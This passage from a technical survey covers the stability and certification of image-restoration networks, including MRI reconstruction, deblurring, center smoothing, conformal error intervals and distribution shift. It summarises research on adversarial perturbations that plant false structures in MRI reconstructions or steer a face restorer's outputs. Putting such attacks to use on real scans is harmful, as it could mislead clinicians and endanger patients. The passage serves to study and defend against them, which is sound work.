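The proof covers exactly the images that G can produce. If G never learned to produce drops on the lens, the classifier may fail on every frame that has them and the proof will still be valid. It is less dangerous for G to produce images outside the intended set. Some of these may show one sign changed into another, which makes the specification impossible to satisfy and causes false alarms, but the extra images don't reduce the proof's coverage.

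Checking for missing images requires data that the generator hasn't seen. Engineers could collect pairs of clear and rainy photographs of the same scene and, for each pair, search for the z that brings G(x₀, z) closest to the real rainy image. If the specification also allows a norm ball of radius δ around the generator's output, it covers every rainy image for which the remaining distance is at most δ. If all of 3,000 independent pairs are covered, the rule of three from the section on testing implies, at 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of pairs from that source are uncovered. A poor search for z can only make the coverage look worse than it is.

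Such pairs are hard to collect because cars and pedestrians move while the weather changes. Simulated rain avoids that problem but only checks coverage of the simulator's images. δ may also have to be large, because a generator can draw convincing rain with every streak a few pixels away from where it fell in the photograph. The distance between the two images is then large for the same reason as in the one-pixel shift.

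## Why can a small disturbance ruin a restored image?

A restoration network often has to output detail that its input has lost, whereas a classifier's input usually still shows enough to determine the label. The restoration network fills in the missing detail with patterns learned from other images, so its mistakes can look like real anatomy or a real road marking, and they can depend on invisible differences in the input.

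### What the measurement loses

Restoration is an inverse problem, which means working out a cause from its effect. The usual model is

*y = Ax + e,*

where x is the true image, A is the process that turns it into a measurement, e is noise and y is what the restorer gets.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly an image contains wave patterns of each width and direction, called spatial frequencies. Measuring all of them is slow, so an accelerated scan skips most. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) kept 17,178 of 102,400 frequencies, about 17%, in its knee scans. Two images that differ only in the skipped frequencies produce the same measurement. The differences that A erases form its null space. A restorer has to fill in the erased part from its training data or an assumption about what images look like.

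Blur loses information too. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours erases fine stripes that repeat every three pixels, because any three neighbouring values in such a pattern average to plain grey. Stripes that repeat every 3.1 pixels survive at about 4% of their strength. A deblurring network has to magnify them about 25 times to restore them, and it magnifies noise with the same pattern as well. If an attacker added stripes with this spacing and a strength of 1/255 to the blurred photograph, they would be too faint to see, but the restored photograph would have stripes of about 25/255. In 2022, Kanchana Vaishnavi Gandikota and colleagues attacked trained deblurring networks and found that imperceptible changes to the input could drastically change the output's content.

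One check is to apply A to the restored image and compare the result with y. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* distinguishes false structures that contradict the measurement from those in the null space of A. The check can't detect null-space structures, because A maps them to zero.

### Why accuracy can force instability

Suppose a restorer f recovers two images, x₁ and x₂, to within an error δ from noise-free measurements. Its two outputs must then be at least ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ apart, while its two inputs are only ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ apart. The Lipschitz constant L is at least the ratio of these distances:

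*L ≥ (‖x₁ − x₂‖ − 2δ) / ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖.*

Let x₁ be a scan of a healthy knee and x₂ a scan of the same knee with a torn ligament. Suppose the images differ by 10, their measurements differ by 0.1, and the restorer is accurate to within 1. Then L is at least (10 − 2)/0.1 = 80. A disturbance of length 0.1 can change the torn knee's measurements into the healthy knee's, and the restorer then outputs an accurate image of a healthy knee.

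A more stable restorer has to be less accurate. With L = 10, its error on at least one of the two knees is 4.5 or more, and with L = 1 it is at least 4.95. But a less stable restorer can be more accurate only while the noise is tiny. Once the noise can reach a length of 0.05, both knees can produce the same measurement, halfway between the two clean ones, and any image the restorer outputs for it is at least 5 away from one of the true images.

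Nina Gottschling and colleagues develop this argument in *The troublesome kernel* (2020), showing that a method that does too well on one image can wrongly transfer its details to another. They also show that such failures are not rare events, because a continuous restorer gives nearly the same wrong output for every disturbance close to the harmful one, and random noise has some chance of producing such a disturbance. "Not rare" here means a probability above zero, which could still be very small, as Buğday, Saeys and Peck explain in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026).

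The bound applies to any restorer, whether a neural network or a classical algorithm, but only if the images the restorer must handle include a pair like the two knees. If A preserves the differences between all plausible images reasonably well, a restorer can be both accurate and stable.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the size of false details as well. If a restorer outputs only realistic images that fit the measurement, its false details can't be larger than the greatest distance between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurement. The paper also proves that small false details are inevitable if the restorer's outputs vary too little, either between noisy versions of a measurement or between repeated runs on one measurement.

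### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They searched for small changes to an image that would alter a network's reconstruction as much as possible. For Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, an invisible change created false structures that would be hard to dismiss as unphysical. A larger change, still almost invisible, made the reconstruction nearly unrecognisable. The researchers also drew a small symbol on an image for AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans. As they increased the disturbance to its measurements, the symbol gradually disappeared from the reconstruction.

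They also drew letters and card symbols on images without adding any disturbance. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all the letters and symbols. Deep MRI kept them clearly visible, although its training images had contained nothing similar. It was excellent at preserving detail but also highly sensitive to tiny disturbances, which is the combination the instability bound predicts. Three of the networks got worse when they received more measurements than in training, although the extra measurements should have made the task easier.

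Classical methods, which use compressed sensing, reconstructed images from the same disturbed measurements without visible harm. Compressed sensing looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple structure. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable methods for image reconstruction.

Genzel and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion after training more than 25 networks. They compared the networks with total-variation minimization, a classical method that keeps the total brightness change between neighbouring pixels as small as the measurement allows. This method has a proven error bound for images made of flat regions. Unlike Antun and colleagues, they also designed an attack for the classical method.

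In every setting tested, the networks were at least as robust as total variation. On simulated MRI scans of overlapping ellipses, the networks' errors were almost imperceptible up to disturbances of 3% of the measurement's length. At the highest level tested, false ellipses appeared, but total variation produced the same ellipses from the same disturbed measurements. The attack had therefore put ellipses into the data, and the networks had restored them faithfully. On real knee scans, strong attacks created tiny false vessels in the fat near the edge of the image but left the medically important centre largely intact.

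In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) built separate attacks against two trained networks (U-Net and VarNet), a classical sparsity method, and an untrained network, which is fitted from scratch to each scan. They tested the attacks on ten knee images, with a quarter of the usual measurements. Each method performed much worse under its own attack. As Antun and colleagues had found, a disturbance designed for U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, but one designed for the classical method also had only a mild effect on U-Net.

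Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the teams attacked different methods. An attack tailored to a network is a poor test of a classical algorithm, and standard attacks test unusual defences poorly for the same reason. Darestani and colleagues don't rank the four methods, because their search may have found the worst disturbance for one but not for another.

Genzel and colleagues offer another explanation, that the networks Antun and colleagues tested were apparently trained without noise. In one of their own experiments, a network trained on clean measurements failed abruptly at about 15% adversarial noise, while the same design trained with noise did not. The lack of noise in training can't be the full explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data included noise.

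The teams also measured different things. Antun and colleagues looked for visible artefacts, while the other two mostly averaged errors over whole images. In a 320 by 320 image with a typical brightness of 0.3, a false spot of 10 by 10 pixels that is off by 0.3 adds a relative ℓ2 error of only about 3%. A radiologist might mistake that spot for a lesion, even though it barely changes the error curve.

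Classical methods do not seem safer against attacks designed for them. They may even be worse at showing small lesions. Darestani and colleagues found that trained networks recovered small pathological features better than classical methods did. But matching a classical method is a modest standard, and none of these experiments proves that a network is stable.

### Inserting a chosen detail

Buğday and colleagues went further by choosing which false detail should appear. Their attack adjusts the raw MRI data so that the restored image contains a short white line in the centre and otherwise stays the same. They tested it on pretrained versions of U-Net and VarNet.

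To check that the disturbance was hard to see, they reconstructed the original and altered data with a simple method that uses no network, and compared the results. They then compared the networks' outputs for the same data. The table gives average similarities in decibels (PSNR). A drop of 20 decibels means that the typical pixel difference, relative to the brightest pixel, has grown tenfold. The last column shows approximately how much this difference grew.

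| Network and scans | Simple reconstructions | Network outputs | Growth in difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one receiver coil | 55.6 | 34.2 | 12 times |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 | 12 times |
| U-Net, brain, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 | 61 times |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 | 9 times |
| VarNet, brain, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 | 8 times |

The networks clearly magnified the disturbance, but the attack was not always as precise as intended. For U-Net on brain scans, the average error was 76% of the image's magnitude. A short line could not cause that much error, so at least some of those images must have been damaged more widely. Buğday and colleagues take the attack's tiny final loss as evidence of success, but a tiny loss is hard to interpret because the raw data are in very small units.

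They also conclude that such false details can easily arise from noise alone, but their experiment doesn't show this, because an optimizer chose the disturbance. When Genzel and colleagues replaced their adversarial disturbance of the knee scans with the same amount of random noise, the noise did not impair the networks.

False details also occur without an attacker. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning tool for reconstructing MRI scans. Image quality in accelerated scans was the same as or better than in standard scans for 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. Some artefacts in the temporal lobes looked like possible disease, but other images of the same patients showed no lesions there. The study compared a faster scan plus the network with a standard scan, so the faster scan, rather than the network, may have caused some of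 the artefacts.

### Why realistic images make it worse

A restoration model can avoid a confident mistake by outputting a blurry compromise between the possible images, but users generally want a sharp one. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that producing sharper images makes deterministic restoration less stable.

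A restorer can aim for two goals, perfect perceptual quality and perfect consistency. Perfect perceptual quality means that restored images have the same distribution as real ones, so nobody could tell the two collections apart. When the degradation process has no noise, perfect consistency means that degrading the restored image again gives exactly the original measurement. When the process is noisy, it means that the measurements associated with each restored image have the same distribution as if that image had been the true one. If a restorer meets both goals, its pairs of restored image and measurement have exactly the same distribution as pairs of real image and measurement.

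A deterministic restorer, which always gives the same output for the same input, can't do this when a measurement leaves several images possible. For example, a blurred digit might be equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. The restorer can produce 3s and 8s in the right proportions over many similar measurements only by switching between them in response to tiny differences. If the two digits are 10 apart and the output switches when the input moves by 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000. Matching the true distribution more closely requires the output to switch over even smaller changes in the input.

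The theorem makes this precise with the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far one would have to move the restorer's pairs, on average, to match the distribution of real pairs:

*L ≥ m₁/√W − m₂.*

Reducing W by a factor of 100 makes the first term ten times as large, and L grows without limit as W approaches zero. The theorem assumes only that the restorer is deterministic, that the images and measurements have a joint probability density, and that the degradation is not invertible, meaning the measurement does not always determine the image. It holds for any network design and for degradations with or without noise.

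The constants m₁ and m₂ are positive, but the theorem doesn't give their values, so it can't be used to predict the sensitivity of a particular network. L is also a worst case over all measurements, so a single unstable region would make it large.

A one-number "image" shows why both goals matter. Let x come from a standard normal distribution, and let y be x plus noise from the same distribution. The restorer f(y) = y/√2 produces outputs with the right distribution, and its Lipschitz constant is only 0.71, so requiring realistic outputs doesn't by itself force instability. But this restorer's output rises in proportion to y, whereas the true x varies even when y is fixed. A deterministic function can reproduce that variation only by switching rapidly between outputs as y changes.

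Ohayon and colleagues tested the prediction on 14 networks that enlarge images fourfold. They changed each input value by at most 1/255 and measured how much the output changed. Networks whose outputs matched real pairs more closely tended to be more sensitive, for all three ways of shrinking the test images. Some networks did poorly on both measures. The theorem allows this because it only sets a minimum for L.

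They also attacked GFPGAN, which turns small, noisy portraits into sharp ones, by trying to make a gender classifier label the restored faces as female. With changes of up to 16/255, the share that a separate classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. For a network trained on the same data that produces blurrier images, the share fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%. The altered GFPGAN portraits could still be plausible matches for the tiny input, so they are not necessarily bad restorations. The harm is that an attacker can influence which of the plausible faces another component uses to make a decision.

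### What random sampling changes

A restorer that also takes a random number as input can meet both goals without the rapid switching. In the one-number example, let z be a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and use

*f(y, z) = y/2 + z/√2.*

The outputs and measurements now have exactly the right joint distribution. For any fixed z, moving y by 0.1 moves the output by only 0.05. The variety in the outputs comes from z, so the restorer doesn't have to produce it from tiny differences in y.

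Sampling can't recover lost information, however. The average squared error of this restorer is 1, twice that of the deterministic estimate y/2. In the digit example, even a perfect sampler shows the wrong digit half the time. A doctor who sees only one sample can't tell from it how uncertain the restoration is. Running the sampler several times would at least reveal the uncertainty, which is useful for the error intervals in the next section.

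Many diffusion-based restorers draw random samples, so the theorem does not imply that they are unstable, though they may still be. For linear inverse problems, *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) reports theoretical results on stability under measurement noise, but the same analysis reveals a weakness to outliers, which are measured values that are very unlikely under the assumed noise model. The paper proposes a modified sampler with a guarantee of robustness against them.

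Diffusion models can also run deterministically by solving a differential equation. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) finds that this process can magnify small numerical errors during reconstruction, and proves that this almost surely happens for infinite-dimensional images. These errors arise inside the computation, so the result does not measure how easily an attacker could exploit a disturbed scan. The attacks on diffusion purifiers described earlier are more direct evidence that an optimizer can steer a diffusion model, although they were designed to change a classifier's label, not to make the restored image less accurate.

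### Stable networks that nobody can compute

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that, for some inverse problems, a stable and accurate network exists but no training algorithm can find it. TheScienceBreaker's *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* explains that more data or computing power cannot remove this barrier, but asking for less accuracy can.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the measurement is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now two pixel values, and the desired restoration minimizes

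*|x₁| + (1 + s)·|x₂|.*

The correct restorer puts all of y in the first pixel if s is positive, returning (y, 0), and in the second if s is negative, returning (0, y). Both networks are trivial and perfectly stable. But a program can read only finitely many digits of s before it stops. If those digits are all zero, s could still be slightly positive or negative, so the program can't determine which network to output. For y = 1, the two possible answers are about 1.41 apart, so no program can guarantee an error below about 0.71. A program that always splits y equally between the pixels guarantees an error of about 0.71.

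Colbrook and colleagues construct problems for which no algorithm can reliably produce a network accurate to K digits. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with an unlimited amount of training data, while it can reach K − 2 digits with a limited amount. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but does not show that MRI or deblurring is one of them.

The same researchers also found conditions under which training works. Buğday and colleagues describe their FIRENETs as efficiently trainable and provably stable. Accepting lower accuracy helps in other settings too. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that when the noise is large, networks can produce solutions that are very robust relative to the noise level, although high accuracy and stability together appear to be out of reach.

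## How can the error of a restored image be bounded?

A restored image has no single right label, so a guarantee about it must specify which properties to preserve. It might limit the distance between two images, set a tolerance for each pixel, or require a particular feature, such as a tumour, to stay visible. Because a distance adds up errors over the whole picture, it can stay small even if the restored image contains a false spot that a radiologist might mistake for a lesion.

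A guarantee also needs something to compare the restored image with. For a restorer f, a true image x, its ordinary measurement y and an added disturbance e,

*‖f(y + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖f(y) − x‖ + ‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖.*

The term ‖f(y) − x‖ is the error the restorer makes without any disturbance, and computing it requires the true image. Lipschitz limits and smoothing bound only the other term, which is the error the disturbance adds, so a restorer can satisfy these bounds and still be wrong. Conformal prediction uses held-out images whose true versions are known to estimate the total error.

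### Denoisers that shrink every difference

Many reconstruction methods alternate between a denoiser D and a step that moves the image towards agreement with the measurement:

*xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − η · Aᵀ(Axₖ − y)).*

Here A is the measurement process, η is a step size, and the transpose Aᵀ turns a mismatch in the measurement into a correction to the image. The same trained denoiser can be used for deblurring, MRI and other problems, since only A changes. With an ordinary denoiser, though, the loop isn't guaranteed to converge.

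The iteration converges if D has a Lipschitz constant q below 1. For a small enough η, the measurement step never moves two images further apart, so each round multiplies the distance between them by at most q. Any two starting images therefore lead to the same result. If q = 0.9, the distance falls to less than 1% of its initial value after 44 rounds.

The same argument bounds the damage from a disturbance. Let Δ be the distance between the final images with and without it, and let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which A stretches an image. Another round leaves both final images where they are, but it also limits their distance to q(Δ + η‖A‖‖e‖). Solving for Δ gives

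*Δ ≤ q · η · ‖A‖ / (1 − q) · ‖e‖.*

This guarantee is deterministic and covers every disturbance without sampling, but it requires D to shrink the differences between clean images too. The crudest such denoiser multiplies its input by q. With that denoiser, we can calculate the final image exactly. The table uses η = ‖A‖ = 1 and compares a pattern that the measurement preserves fully with one that it reduces to 4% of its strength, like the blurred stripes in the previous section.

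| q | Guaranteed limit on magnification | Fully measured pattern: share recovered | Faint pattern: share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99.9% | 62% |

The limit is loose in this example, because at q = 0.9 the loop never magnifies a disturbance more than 1.5 times, but the trade-off remains. A trained denoiser can be more selective in what it shrinks, but it can't leave every clean image unchanged. If q = 0.9, two clean images that are 10 apart must come out at most 9 apart, so D changes at least one of them by 0.5 or more.

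Researchers have tried weaker conditions to protect image quality. In 2019, Ernest Ryu and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of what the denoiser removes, x − D(x), which allows D to leave clean images unchanged. Their convergence proof then needs the measurement step to bring images closer together. The step doesn't do this for images that differ only in the null space of A, so the proof doesn't cover a scan that skips frequencies. In 2022, Samuel Hurault and colleagues built the denoiser as a gradient step on a learned function, which makes the loop converge to a stationary point of a known objective. But there may be several such points, and a small disturbance could send the loop to a different one, so convergence doesn't guarantee stability.

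### Training with added noise

A cheaper approach is to train the restorer on noisier measurements than it will normally get. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, examined how well this works against the worst disturbance of length ε. They measure the robust risk, which is the average over images of

*the largest value of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² with ‖e‖ ≤ ε.*

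Adversarial training minimizes this directly, but it has to search for a harmful e for every training image. Jittering adds random Gaussian noise instead.

The two give exactly the same restorer for one simple problem, in which the images are random mixtures of d known patterns, noise is the only degradation, and the restorer must be linear. The best robust restorer then discards the part of its input that isn't a mixture of those patterns and multiplies the rest by a factor α.

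For example, let the average squared length be 1 for the images and 0.25 for the part of the noise that resembles the patterns. Without an attacker, the best factor α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Against disturbances of length 0.5, the theorem gives α = 0.6. This smaller factor raises the average squared error on undisturbed inputs from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowers the worst-case error from about 0.72 to 0.64. Ordinary training produces the same α if the developer adds more noise with a squared length of 0.42, since 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.42) ≈ 0.6.

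(The formula is exact as the number of patterns goes to infinity and nearly optimal for finite numbers.)

For blur or MRI, Krainovic and colleagues have only a conjecture, supported by simulations. The best amount of shrinkage for each pattern depends on how strongly A preserves it. Jittering adds noise of equal strength in every direction, which generally produces slightly different amounts of shrinkage from the best ones.

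Their experiments with U-Nets are consistent with this. The networks denoised and deblurred photographs and reconstructed knee MRI scans from a quarter of the usual measurements. In denoising, jittering matched adversarial training on worst-case error and did better on undisturbed images. In deblurring and MRI, jittering was more robust than standard training but less robust than adversarial training. Standard training was also least robust on these two problems. In the published examples, the disturbances that visibly harmed a standard network had about 17% of the measurement's length for denoising, 5% for MRI and 3% for deblurring.

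Training the denoising network took 3.0 GPU hours with jittering, the same as with standard training, and 12.2 with adversarial training. But jittering gives smoother images when the noise level is set for large disturbances, especially in deblurring. This is worrying for medical use, where the lost detail might be the reason for the scan. A related method that directly penalizes the network's sensitivity smoothed less in tests on greyscale photographs but took four times as long per pass through the data.

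The word "provably" in the title applies to the linear case. Krainovic and colleagues measured the U-Nets' robustness only with a gradient attack. Even in the linear case, the theorem is about an average over images and doesn't limit the error of any single image.

### Choosing a central output

Randomized smoothing certifies a label by taking a vote among noisy copies of the input, but voting doesn't work for restored images because no two are identical. Averaging the outputs instead does little for a linear restorer, because the noise averages out and leaves the original output, as Krainovic and colleagues point out. A few wildly wrong outputs can also shift the average substantially.

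*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, typically 10,000 times, and runs the network on every noisy copy. It returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. Because this is one of the network's actual outputs, the method doesn't blur images by averaging them.

To certify the result, the procedure draws up to a million fresh copies and looks for a radius R around the chosen output that contains a large share of theirs. The share must be large enough that, after any input change of length ε, more than half of the outputs would still be within R. The bound behind ordinary smoothing gives the requirement, including a small safety margin:

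*required share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ).*

The fraction of outputs that R must include is 87% for ε = σ and 98.3% for ε = 2σ. Sampling error raises it further. With 10,000 fresh copies and ε = 2σ, it becomes 99.95%, so R must include all but about five of the outputs.

Suppose an attacker changes the input. More than half of the new outputs are within R of the old centre. A perfectly chosen new centre has at least half of them within a radius no larger than R. These two groups must share an output, so the centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the perfect centre is NP-complete for some distances, and using an approximate centre raises the limit to 3R. The certificate holds with 99% probability over the sampling.

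The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Kumar and Goldstein applied the method to a face detector, measuring the overlap of two boxes as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. On 50 test images with ε = 2σ, the median certified overlap stayed above 80% for input changes of up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, so for at least half of the images no such change could move the box much. The certificate only bounds overlap with the box for the unaltered image, so it doesn't establish that either box contains a face. Certification took one to three minutes per example.

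They also certified networks that reconstruct handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from 256 measurements, using total variation distance. This distance subtracts one image from the other and adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels in the result. It ignores uniform changes in brightness and is a poor safeguard for small details. A false spot of 10 by 10 pixels that is off by 0.3 would contribute 40 jumps of 0.3, or 12 in total, while two 320 by 320 greyscale images can be about 200,000 apart. A certified distance that is tiny on that scale could therefore still allow the spot.

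Perceptual distance, which compares images by the features another network extracts from them, is closer to what people notice. But it satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so the limit on the error grows from 3R to 10R.

### Deterministic bounds on a decoded image

Bound propagation can also handle outputs that are images. A verifier needs the error as a single number built from operations it supports, and the absolute value of a pixel's error r is just two ReLU neurons:

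*|r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r).*

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the mean absolute error of a decoder that turns a noisy radio signal into a picture. The pictures are 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the largest of the three networks has 143,400 parameters. The bound is guaranteed to hold for every signal in a stated set. It covers the total error because the verifier can compare the decoder's output with the original image.

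For the largest network, ordinary training gave an error bound above 1, which is useless because pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder with a penalty on the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. This reduced the product from 215.6 to 25.5 and the error bound to 0.08. Stronger penalties ruined image quality at all three network sizes, so they could not lower the bound much further.

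Describing the disturbance with fewer numbers also helped, as it does for brightness. An error in the receiver's estimate of the radio channel rotates every symbol in the signal by the same angle. A verifier that lets each symbol rotate separately covers many signals that can't occur. Treating the rotation as shared lowered the largest network's median bound from 0.46 to 0.27. For errors of up to 10°, it raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192.

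Le and colleagues' bound applies only to signals in which the noise in each value stays within a limit, such as three standard deviations. A single value stays within that limit 99.7% of the time, but the largest network receives 512 values, and the chance that all of them do is only about 25%. In a test with real radios, the worst error was 0.082, below the certified 0.128, but a test like this can't check every signal the bound covers.

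The mean error can also be low when a small part of the image is badly wrong. In a 32 by 32 image, a mean error of 0.08 allows a patch of 9 by 9 pixels to be completely wrong if the rest is perfect.

### Calibrating on held-out scores

Without analysing the network itself, conformal prediction measures its errors on held-out examples and uses them to set a limit on the error for the next one.

Suppose a developer has 99 held-out images and computes a score for each, such as the largest error of any restored pixel. For 90% coverage, the limit is the score with rank

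*⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 90,*

counting from the smallest. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the limit. If the 90th smallest score is 0.12, the developer can therefore state with 90% probability that no pixel of the next restored image will be off by more than 0.12.

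This needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but the next image must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which a change of weather or an attacker can easily prevent.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A developer who wants assurance about the set actually collected can use more scores and a higher rank. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the second-largest of 8,000 scores, which gives at least 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence.

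### Bounds for large masks

Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, which introduced the approach, the largest output listed is for street scenes and contains 8,294,400 numbers, one for each of 12 classes at each of 720 × 960 pixels. Certifying each of these pixels separately, with an error rate of 0.1% per pixel, would produce about 690 false certificates per image on average.

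The method instead gives each altered image a single score, the largest deviation among its outputs, with each deviation scaled by how much that output normally varies. A limit on this score covers all pixels at once. The calibration examples are random alterations of one image, so the guarantee applies to further random alterations of that image. The method uses the limit to calculate a range for each class score and marks a pixel as robust if its original class scores highest throughout those ranges.

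A box-shaped bound in eight million dimensions is very loose, since it allows every output to reach its extreme at once. The first method therefore trained a small network to imitate the large one, computed the small network's possible outputs deterministically, and enlarged that set by a conformal limit on the difference between the two networks. This method failed when many pixels could change. The later method replaced the small network with mixtures of 4,000 sampled outputs, which allows changes to the whole image.

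| Images | Input size | Network parameters | Coverage / confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 99.9% / 99.7% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 99.9% / 99.7% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5 million | 99.9% / 99.7% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 1024 × 2048, colour | 65.9 million | 99% / 99.7% | 3.5 minutes |

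(The last row uses the simple box-shaped bound.)

These networks are far larger than the radio decoder, but the guarantee is much weaker. Hashemi and colleagues describe the altered images as adversarial examples, although their method draws them at random. Up to one alteration in a thousand may fall outside the bounds, and an attacker would search for one of those. By the rough calculation in the section on attacks, an optimized change has about 55 times the effect of a random one on a small colour image, and 1,440 times the effect on a 720 by 960 colour image. The method is a reasonable way to measure tolerance to random changes, but it shouldn't be read as protection against an attacker.

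### Error intervals and the missed lesion

A developer usually wants each pixel of a restored image to have an interval that is wider where the restoration is less certain. In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to calibrate such intervals, including for MRI.

One can start with any rough estimate uᵢ of the uncertainty at pixel i, for example the spread of several random restorations of the same measurement. The interval around the restored value x̂ᵢ is

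*x̂ᵢ − λuᵢ to x̂ᵢ + λuᵢ,*

and calibration chooses the common factor λ. For each held-out image, the score could be the smallest λ for which the intervals contain at least 90% of the true pixel values. With 99 images, the developer again takes the 90th smallest score. If this is 2.5, a pixel restored as 0.40 with uᵢ = 0.02 gets the interval from 0.35 to 0.45. The guarantee is then that, with 90% probability, the intervals for the next image contain at least 90% of its true pixel values. Angelopoulos and colleagues limit a slightly different quantity, the average share of pixels outside their intervals, and choose λ so that the limit holds with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration images.

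The coverage holds even when the uncertainty estimates are poor, but the intervals are then wide in the wrong places. An interval that includes the brightness of both healthy tissue and a tumour is valid but of little use to a radiologist.

The same idea works for segmentation masks. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* treats the segmentation network as a black box and uses its class probabilities for each pixel.

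A guarantee that a certain share of pixels lie within their intervals can hold even when the restored image contains the error that matters most. In a 320 by 320 scan, 90% coverage allows 10,240 of the 102,400 pixels to lie outside their intervals, while a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels takes up only 100. The restorer could erase such a lesion from every scan, with narrow intervals around the false healthy tissue, without violating the guarantee.

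Requiring the intervals to contain every pixel of an image doesn't solve the problem, because coverage is also an average over patients. If 5% of scans contain a lesion, the intervals can fail on all of those scans and still reach 95% coverage.

A better specification makes the lesion the unit of calibration. The developer would collect scans with confirmed lesions, compute the score only from the pixels inside each lesion, and calibrate on those scores. With 99 independent patients, the 90th smallest score gives 90% coverage for lesions from the same source. Rare kinds of lesion could still account for most failures, so any kind that needs its own guarantee also needs its own calibration set. The developer also needs a trustworthy image of every lesion. For accelerated MRI, that means a full scan of each patient, because a lesion that appears only in the skipped measurements can't be found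 in the fast scan.

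## What can be guaranteed for inputs unlike the training data?

Calibrating on held-out images gives a guarantee only for future images from the same source. The guarantee no longer applies when a car leaves the city where engineers collected its data, or when a hospital buys a new scanner. Any guarantee for the new images has to assume something about how they differ from the old ones.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

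Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was built to show the problem. In the training images, every digit from 0 to 4 is green and every digit from 5 to 9 is red, and the network has to put each digit in the right group. The correct label could depend on the digit's shape or on its colour, and the training data would be identical in both cases. A training method would therefore return the same network in either case.

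For a green 7, the correct answer is "high" in the first world and "low" in the second, so any fixed answer from that network is wrong in one of them. If the network answers at random, its chance of error is still at least ½ in one of the worlds. More training images with the same colouring don't help either.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier tested on images with the colours swapped. The classifier separates the training classes perfectly but fails on the test set, because colour was the easier rule to learn. People consider this a mistake only because they already assume that shape matters.

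### A change of hospital

A network can lose accuracy when real data come from a new source. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the network has to detect tumours. A standard network trained on images from three of the hospitals was 93.2% accurate on held-out images from those hospitals, but only 70.3% accurate on images from a hospital it had not been trained on.

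Later work passed 90% at the new hospital, for example by randomly varying the stain colours during training. Varying the colours adds the assumption, which the original data couldn't supply, that the exact shade of the stain is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### If the shift is small

One possible assumption is that the new distribution is close to the old one. Total variation distance measures this as the smallest share of examples that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Take a perception network with a 2% error rate and a shift of 0.05. Out of 10,000 frames, the network originally gets 200 wrong. Replacing 500 frames adds at most 500 errors, so the new error rate is at most

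*2% + 5% = 7%.*

Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance H instead, which compares the square roots of the probabilities p and q that the two distributions give to each outcome:

*H² = ½ · Σ (√p − √q)².*

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the old error rate is e and H is at most ρ (and ρ is not too large), the new error rate is at most

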